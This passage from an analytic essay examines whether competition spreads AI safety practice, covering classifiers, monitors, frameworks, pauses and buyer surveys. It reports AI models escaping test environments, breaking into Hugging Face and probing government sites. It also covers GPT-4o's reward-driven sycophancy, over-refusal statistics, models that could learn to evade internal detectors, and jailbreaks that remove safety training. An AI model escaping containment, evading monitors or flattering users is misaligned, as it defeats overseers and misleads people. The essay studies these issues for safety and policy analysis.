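This division of labour matters to the race to the top. In 2022, a developer who wanted a much better assistant had to use a method that could also teach restraint, so the commercial benefit came with a safety method. A reward for correct code does not take harm into account. Developers can now get a large part of a model's value from such rewards, and have to add caution afterwards or preserve it from an earlier stage. Experiments on reasoning models found that this had mixed results.

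### Interpretability as a commercial method

Interpretability is a harder test of the race-to-the-top argument than RLHF because it earned nothing for years. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. He warned that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay for explanations, and that competitors who wanted to prevent this should invest too. He gave the example of mortgage lending, where the law may require lenders to explain their decisions and so prevent them from using a model that nobody can explain.

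The science was some way from such a product. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features (combinations of neurons that represent a recognisable concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic would have found about 3 per cent. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, though Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems by 2027.

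His history of the field also complicates the claim that Anthropic's example led rivals to start interpretability teams. Chris Olah began the work at Google and continued it at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic extended it to language models, but the idea was already familiar to the companies that followed.

By late 2026 there was a market for interpretability tools, and Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed, was central to it. The company raised 150 million dollars in 2026 at a valuation of 1.25 billion, according to its profile in AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. Goodfire works in medicine, the sort of market Amodei had in mind. With the Mayo Clinic, one of its partners, it produced a free resource of predictions about 4.2 million genetic variants. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, has argued that many clinical uses of AI remain blocked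 because models are disconnected from real-world understanding.

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The acquisition price under discussion was at least four times the valuation at which Goodfire had raised money. Goodfire reportedly declined. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give Goodfire the job of monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely,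 thought this looked a lot like contract work but was still glad of it.

A leading rival did come to want interpretability about five years after Anthropic began paying for it, but the reported reason was a practical emergency. Nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI feared losing customers to a more explainable Claude. The case supports a modest version of the argument, in which a careful company pays for a method until somebody needs it. Investors, including Anthropic, have supplied most of the publicly known funding. By contrast, every large developer funds RLHF and AI feedback from its ordinary training budget, which product revenue helps to cover.

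The market may also favour uses that are bad for safety. Goodfire has developed a technique that turns signals inside a model into rewards for training it. This is a sellable way to change a model's behaviour, but a model that learns to satisfy an internal detector may learn to evade it, making the detector much less useful as an independent check. Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher quoted by VentureBeat on the business case, went further and called interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

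### Which safe defaults are common

If the race to the top has worked, cautious behaviour should be common across products even when nobody has asked for it. It mostly is for plainly harmful requests. The comparison covering the most developers is in the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) by Nous Research, a company that regards most refusals as faults. Its staff wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that frontier models typically refuse, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each model refused. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, where refusals earned points.

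| Developer | Models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 28.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 19.1 and 24.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 15.4 and 17.0 |
| OpenAI (hosted) | GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 11.3 to 17.7 |
| OpenAI (open weights) | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 and 5.6 |

Five of the six developers' models refused most of the time, so a shared norm seems to exist. Grok 4 is the exception, and the gap between its score and GPT-5's is equivalent to about 66 of the 166 prompts. A large company can evidently depart from the norm and stay at the frontier. The agreement among the others is partly a result of the test's design, because Nous Research chose its categories from what frontier models already refuse. Nous Research also published the test alongside its own model, which had the highest score,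 57.1.

The products differ much more when people try to jailbreak them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking technique to get DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The US government was promoting American AI at the time, so it was not a neutral judge, but the gap is very large. On the plain requests of the Hermes test, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 were only 17 points apart.

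OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, with some outside safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped a simulated user with misuse, including drug synthesis and attack planning, far more readily than its own models did. Yet GPT-4o refuses most of the plain requests in the Hermes test, so refusing a single blunt question is a poor guide to how a model behaves over a long conversation. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also made up more answers. The companies had chosen opposite defaults for questions a model is unsure about. Anthropic also saw some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except o3.

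Safety also varied widely between developers in Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI agents. Refusing obviously harmful requests has become common, and it is also the default that a customer or journalist can check most easily. Resistance to determined users and candour about uncertainty vary between companies and are harder to see from outside.

### What users can undo

A safety default lasts only as long as the developer controls the model. Meta trained a separate preference model for the safety training of Llama 2-Chat. In autumn 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* that they could remove that training from the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

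Hermes 4 is an open and lawful example of the same freedom. Nous Research built the larger versions by doing its own training on Meta's Llama 3.1. In reasoning mode, Hermes 4 scored 57.1 on the refusal test, compared with 21.7 for Meta's own assistant. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models refused more than any others in the comparison, but their weights are also public, so users can modify them to refuse less.

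Lambert notes that developers now do much of their fine-tuning on models that have already had extensive preference training, so a firm that adapts one for customer service inherits its conversational style and its refusals. Releasing such models openly spreads safe defaults to people who never think about them, but anyone who objects to the defaults can remove them.

The people who object include criminals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers pass on access to company-hosted models, which makes it harder for a company to know who is really using its model.

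The agency did not say that attackers had retrained the models, and they may not have needed to. The frameworks were designed for authorised security testing, and a request to probe a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether or not the owner has agreed to it. The agency also said none of the weaknesses under attack were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Even so, for this kind of harm the careful companies' standards matter less than the least restricted model that is good enough for the job, and a race to the top can raise average standards without making that model any more restricted.

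### Alignment as a moat

In their 2022 paper on the helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic warned of a further danger in making safety profitable. If alignment became tied up with commercial moats (advantages that keep competitors out), they wrote, this "could reduce the overall net level of safety of the AI ecosystem". They were concerned that companies might collect human comparisons from conversations with customers and then cite customers' privacy as a reason not to share them. They wanted developers to keep alignment data separate from commercial data and publish it, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a dataset for everyone. They said they would release their own comparisons, and Anthropic did.

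The logic applies to methods as well as data. The owner of a profitable method has a reason to share it if they want rivals to follow, and a reason to withhold it if they want to stay ahead. Amodei's essay contains both reasons. His threat to rivals works only if Anthropic might keep an advantage in interpretability, but his advice to invest would be much less useful if Anthropic had not published its results.

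RLHF and Constitutional AI have spread quickly since 2022 because their inventors published the methods, but developers have been less open about the data and training details behind their models. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI declined to describe the model's data or training method in any detail, citing competition as well as safety. There are good reasons for some secrecy. Bai and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the sign of the reward and train it to be harmful, which researchers had once done to GPT-2 by accident. But that worry applies to the published methods as much as to the data.

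Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a model. Goodfire could trace Olmo's new willingness to help with harmful requests to individual training examples because Ai2 publishes every preferred and rejected answer, along with intermediate versions of the model. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI with the access it grants them, though Goodfire is to publish findings as the work goes on.

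## Whether safeguards that cost money spread as well

RLHF and AI feedback improve the product, so their spread is weak evidence for the fifth claim, that a profitable method's success raises the industry's norms. A harder test is whether rivals also adopt safeguards that earn little and make their products more expensive or more annoying to use. Under the adoption rule, they should do so only if the safeguard gets cheaper, buyers start to value it, or something outside the market, such as an accident or a government, pushes them.

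### What it costs to screen for weapons

Determined users can often get around the refusals that harmlessness training teaches. Anthropic therefore adds a second layer, Constitutional Classifiers, to guard against requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. These are separate models that check conversations and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. Hardly any customers ask for help with such weapons, but all of them bear the higher computing costs of screening and risk having harmless questions blocked by mistake.

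Anthropic has published the computing costs and wrongful refusals of its safeguards. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of extra computing power, and that an updated version reduced both. A year later, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gave fuller figures. The updated version had cut the share of successful jailbreaks in tests from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but it raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refused a further 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. An experimental classifier that read each answer together with the request worked better but raised computing costs by 50 per cent. The system Anthropic chose raises them by about 1 per cent, and in a month of real use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

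The 23.7 per cent overhead is more than twice the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Anthropic's researchers seem to have reached a similar view, writing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the first system's overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the method.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A first check reads the activity inside Claude's network, which the model has already computed in the course of answering, so the check costs almost nothing. It passes suspicious exchanges to a slower and more accurate classifier. Because the first check never refuses a request itself, it can raise plenty of false alarms without annoying anyone. The average added cost is

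*c* + *f* × *C*

where *c* is the cost of the first check, *f* is the share of exchanges it passes on, and *C* is the cost of the thorough classifier. Suppose *c* is close to zero and *C* is 50 per cent. If the first check passes on 2 exchanges in every 100, the system adds about 1 per cent.

The first check grew out of Anthropic's interpretability research, so a programme that earned nothing for years helped make another unprofitable safeguard cheap. This supports the company version of the argument, because a firm with no interest in weapons screening would have had little reason to do this work.

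### Which rivals followed, and why

Anthropic switched on its weapons safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A month earlier, OpenAI had put a monitor for biological and chemical threats on its o3 and o4-mini models, and it added more screening when it launched ChatGPT agent that July. Anthropic (2026) reported, in its account of the third version of its safety policy, that some companies had adopted classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own, but it did not name them.

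The dates are consistent with OpenAI imitating Anthropic, which had published its method in February 2025. But OpenAI had also promised in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, not to deploy any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as such a model for biology. Anthropic likewise says it developed its classifiers to comply with its own framework. At both companies the immediate cause was a promise they had published earlier, and no law required either of them to act. These cases are counterexamples to the strict form of the first claim, that developers widely adopt a safety method only if it doesn't make their products worse.

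The counterexamples cover only a few companies, and they concern a safeguard whose cost fell by more than 90% and models that the developer runs on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's screening, so a classifier offers little protection when a company publishes its weights, however little the classifier costs.

OpenAI has since adopted a much more expensive version of a related safeguard, this time to monitor its own models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes monitoring that works in stages, much as Anthropic's does. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat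 safeguards. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

OpenAI applies this monitoring mainly to training and testing inside the company, where, by Leike's reasoning, a high tax is easier to bear. The expense still slows research, and a rival that skips it can move faster. The accidents of summer 2026, rather than sales, explain OpenAI's decision to monitor anyway.

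### Frameworks and the summits that preceded them

A safety framework costs little to publish but can be expensive to follow. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Its if-then commitments required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The company defined the lower sets of safeguards in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, to fill in when it understood the risks better. It hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary standards or shape later laws.

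The dates support Amodei's remark that rivals followed within a few months in OpenAI's case, and fit it less well for the others.

| Developer | First framework | Nearest AI summit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley Park |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Under two months after Bletchley Park |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before Seoul |
| Meta | February 2025 | A week before Paris |

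Britain, South Korea and France hosted international summits on AI, and governments used the first two to seek promises from developers. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed "responsible capability scaling" as the first of nine practices for AI companies. Under it, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready. OpenAI later wrote that it had published its framework "following the Bletchley summit".

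Imitation and government pressure are hard to separate here because the government was asking for something very close to what Anthropic had published a month earlier. Anthropic may have given officials a template that they could then ask every company to follow. If so, Anthropic's example mattered, but more through governments than through competition. The dates give no evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind wrote a framework because customers had begun to prefer Claude.

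At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made a voluntary commitment to governments to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. According to TVC News, governments and companies also agreed that the next summit, in Paris, would define red lines, meaning levels of risk that call for an international response. The Paris summit did not define them. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the French hosts moved the emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI. Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

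Even so, the safety frameworks that several governments had asked for spread across most of the industry in about two years. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 include measures for deployed models, and 11 include measures to protect the model's weights from theft. Only 9 contain capability thresholds, the most demanding part, which turns a general intention into an if-then commitment.

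California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover the models and risks that the Californian and European rules define. A developer that publishes a framework today may simply be obeying the law, so new frameworks are no longer much evidence about norms.

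### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that commits to costly safeguards has to decide what to do if a competitor doesn't. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announced the change publicly, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

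The conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards secretly or lowering them to match the worst competitor. However, they set no fixed minimum apart from OpenAI's own judgment about severe harm. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on some scale and a rival released a comparable system with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The clause therefore ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company, when a race to the top requires companies to try to match the most careful one.

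Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its policy separated what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards it regards as adequate for very capable models are now mostly recommendations for the industry. In place of some hard requirements, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also promised a public risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in certain circumstances, though it said its models did not yet require outside review. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since then, took effect in July and keeps an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

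Anthropic's explanation is unusually useful evidence because the company admitted that parts of its own theory had failed. It counted three successes: the policy had pushed its own staff to build stronger safeguards, the safeguards had proved affordable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. It also credited such policies with informing the laws in California, New York and Europe.

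Anthropic had expected its thresholds to create a shared understanding of danger. When a model crossed one, it planned to show its evidence to rivals and governments, and it expected them to act too. But the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were also ambiguous. Studies of this kind take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

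Cost was the other obstacle. Anthropic said it had been able to apply its weapons safeguards alone and at reasonable expense, but that some of the higher safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible without collective action. The research organisation RAND has described that standard of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it refused to define the higher levels loosely enough to comply with them because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

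This account supports the first claim more than Anthropic's critics might expect. Anthropic, which had done the most to promote costly safeguards, kept the ones it could afford and turned the rest into recommendations. Expecting to be the only company paying for them was enough to make it do this, whether or not the cost reached customers.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, welcomed the roadmap and risk reports and hoped other companies would copy them. It also worried that rivals would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thought being honest about constraints was better than making promises that a company would break in practice. If companies do copy each other's safety policies, they can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones.

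OpenAI's next step went in the other direction. In August 2026, when it had more pressing things to respond to than Anthropic's policy, it said it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable.

### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning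 for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays".

A broader halt followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the public internet during a search task through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was also reviewing other incidents at the time. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according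 to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving this work to offline environments and using its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

An incident was the immediate cause both times. OpenAI's August statement opens with the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, though the company told reporters that its measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The framework also mattered, because it required safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model reached the Critical level. Without that rule, worrying test results might only have delayed the launch. Anthropic may have had a distant influence here, because it had persuaded the industry to write this kind of document.

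Anthropic had no direct influence on OpenAI's decision to stop. Four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said that developers who followed the safeguards in its 186-page report would not need to pause work on their most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection, but OpenAI's pause did not lead Anthropic to stop.

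Government pressure was weak and mixed. Lawmakers and experts were urging developers to slow down, but Donald Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Pressure from employees may have mattered more. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Recruitment is one of the channels in Amodei's theory, and if Freedman is right, it influenced OpenAI through the company's effort to keep its staff.

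After the September halt, OpenAI proposed making such checks routine. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and acknowledged that AI is harder to analyse than aircraft because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. During the September incident, OpenAI's existing safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but because the assumption was written down, OpenAI could see at once that its argument for continuing no longer held. In November, OpenAI's *Managing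 frontier AI risk* set out a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These pauses are the clearest recorded case of a leading developer accepting a loss for safety without a legal requirement. They are weaker evidence of a race to the top, because the developer was responding to its own accidents and its closest rival chose differently. OpenAI's leaders seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff in September that he was considering a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

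On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI can become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty for breaking the rules.

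### The Paris Call

Three weeks before OpenAI's proposal, governments had tried to get a common commitment. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia) signed it. The text that the Dutch government published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but not Sakana AI.

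The United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either, and neither list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. The declaration's promises therefore cover only some frontier developers. Not signing doesn't prove that a company is careless, since Google has had its own framework since 2024.

The developers' firmest commitment is to build mechanisms that can stop their models, including during training and internal use, where OpenAI's accidents had happened that summer. They also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Their commitment to outside testing is more qualified, as they will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. The signatories recognise the value of stronger reporting on serious incidents and of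 exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help them share warnings.

The declaration contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that it lacks teeth. A company that already tests its models with outsiders and can halt its training runs could sign without changing much. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that anyone accepted a new cost. Macron's invitation and a summer of accidents explain the timing better than competition between the companies does. The declaration also refers to a Security Council meeting on AI held in September.

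### The adoption problem

Classifiers, frameworks and pauses all support the view that pressure can make some companies safer. Competition pushes developers to fix faults that annoy their customers, and one company's fix leads its rivals to act faster. Even so, the main objection to relying on a race to the top is the adoption problem: such pressure doesn't ensure that every relevant developer adopts practices that are safe enough.

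"Every" matters because the harm from a catastrophe does not stay with the company that caused it. If several developers each run an independent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

In a hypothetical case with five developers, four each run a 1 per cent risk and the fifth runs 10 per cent, for a combined risk of 13.5 per cent. If the four careful companies halve their risks in a race to the top, the combined risk falls only to 11.8 per cent. If they change nothing and the fifth comes down to their level, it falls to 4.9 per cent. A race among companies that already care about safety therefore does little to reduce the largest risk. Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, which shows how slowly an example can spread to a company less inclined to follow it.

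"Enough" matters because competitors measure themselves against one another, and the best safeguards in the industry may still be inadequate. OpenAI would meet one condition of its 2025 clause by staying more protective than a careless rival, even if its own model were unsafe. The usual conclusion is that governments have to raise minimum standards while companies compete to exceed them. Newsday (2026) reported that Altman made a similar argument at the G7 summit in June 2026, saying that AI safety should not be left to technology companies and that countries need an international forum to agree on rules.

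Defenders can reply that the race to the top was never supposed to be sufficient on its own. Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant from the start to inform laws, and lawmakers find it easier to require something that a company already does. On this view, voluntary practice comes first and legal requirements follow. What one company volunteered in its 2023 framework is now partly compulsory in California and Europe. Classifiers could follow the same path. In 2025, companies would have objected that mandatory weapons screening raised their computing costs by 24 per cent, but the increase is now about 1 per cent.

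The reply is strong, but it makes the value of the race depend on governments acting. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that governments had moved slowly and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. Companies that lead on safety also do not always want the strictest legal minimum. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend an earlier bill, SB 1047, to remove enforcement before any harm had occurred. The governor later vetoed the bill. By Anthropic's description, the newer laws have mainly adopted one of the companies' practices, writing and publishing a framework. They leave developers much of the choice of which expensive safeguards to put in it.

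## What customers reward and punish

Where the law lets developers choose their own safeguards, customers may still influence the choice. Under the adoption rule, a safeguard that doesn't make a product more useful spreads only if buyers pay extra for it. Anthropic assumes they do when it says "the market agrees" about the need for reliable systems.

### What business buyers ask for

Several firms have surveyed business buyers about why they choose one model over another, and some of those firms have invested in AI developers. Menlo Ventures (2025) is an investor in Anthropic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI and published two of the surveys, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, and Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. The other two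 surveys, Futurum Group's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) and Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), come from companies that sell research to businesses.

| Survey | Respondents | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum Group, published June 2025 | 876 decision-makers | Criteria for choosing a supplier: AI expertise 52%, data handling and privacy 51%, price 45%, regulatory expertise 17% |
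| Andreessen Horowitz, May 2025 | 100 chief information officers | Security and cost had gained ground on accuracy and reliability |
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | About 150 technical leaders | Performance, more than price, drove changes of model |
| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Rapid gains in ability led them to adopt Anthropic's models for software and data analysis |
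| Morning Consult, July 2026 | 500 managers at US companies with 5,000 or more staff, from a survey of 3,003 | "Very important": accuracy 78%, security and privacy 75%, legal and compliance requirements 73%, total cost 52% |

Each of the two investors puts the company it backs ahead. For Menlo, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 US decision-makers and estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic earned 40 per cent of business spending on language models, against OpenAI's 27. Andreessen Horowitz gave OpenAI about 56 per cent of spending at large companies. Menlo's estimate counts startups, which Andreessen Horowitz left out, so both could be roughly right. They agree on why Anthropic grew, which is more persuasive coming from backers of rival companies. Although Anthropic is the company best known for promoting caution, both credit its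 growth mainly to its models' ability, above all at writing software, where Menlo put its share at 54 per cent.

Security ranks high in most of these surveys, but buyers mostly mean the protection of their own data. A bank that asks whether a chatbot will leak its customers' records is protecting its own interests, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. An earlier Menlo survey, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in a November 2024 post, found that "security and safety" was the most common reason for changing models, at 46 per cent, just ahead of price (44) and performance (42). Because the survey combined security and safety in one answer, we can't tell how many respondents had safety in mind.

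Buyers may still consider harm to other people when legal and compliance requirements expose them to fines or lawsuits over it. Nearly three-quarters of managers at the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey called those requirements very important. That part of the premium depends on what the law already forbids.

Customers also need to be willing to leave. In his argument about performance taxes, Leike assumed that they could switch easily, but Menlo found that only 11 per cent of its respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 respondents said that switching was getting harder because they had written long instructions for AI agents and tuned those instructions to one company's model. A developer that quietly weakened a safeguard would probably keep most of its business customers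 for some time.

### What people would pay for a safer assistant

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimates how much users would pay for privacy, one kind of safety. In June 2026, Jennifer Zou of the company Profound asked 1,999 US users of AI assistants to choose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people might read the user's conversations, whether the provider trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

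Zou converted people's choices into dollar values. An extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise that no human would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it. Dividing the second effect by the first, using Zou's exact figures, gives the promise a value of $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and avoiding training on users' conversations was worth $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the promise of no human readers was worth $15.24.

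These are substantial sums, but nobody in the experiment had to pay them. Only 18 per cent of the same people had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80 per cent said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they typed. People who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing predicted their behaviour better than a one-point difference in concern on a five-point scale. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, also found a wide gap between worry and behaviour among 300 US users of ChatGPT.

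Customers also care about price, which can work against safety. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, reports a similar experiment with 1,989 Americans in which privacy affected demand, while making a service free raised interest sharply.

Trust did not decide which assistant people used either. Among the 592 of Zou's respondents who ranked both products, 59 per cent considered Claude more trustworthy than ChatGPT. Yet 58 per cent of users mainly used ChatGPT and 7 per cent mainly used Claude. Claude came close to ChatGPT only in coding, where it handled a third of tasks.

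Zou's experiment did not offer anyone a plan with stronger safeguards against misuse or catastrophe, so it does not show how much customers would pay for them. Public worry about AI is poor evidence of that amount. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, but none of them could buy a product that would slow it down. Someone who cancels a subscription in protest gives up all of its usefulness, while the developer loses only one subscription's revenue. People can reasonably keep paying for an assistant while hoping that governments will restrain the company that makes it.

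### How users' approval taught GPT-4o to flatter

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

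OpenAI trains the model with several separately weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

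A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64, and training then makes flattery more likely.

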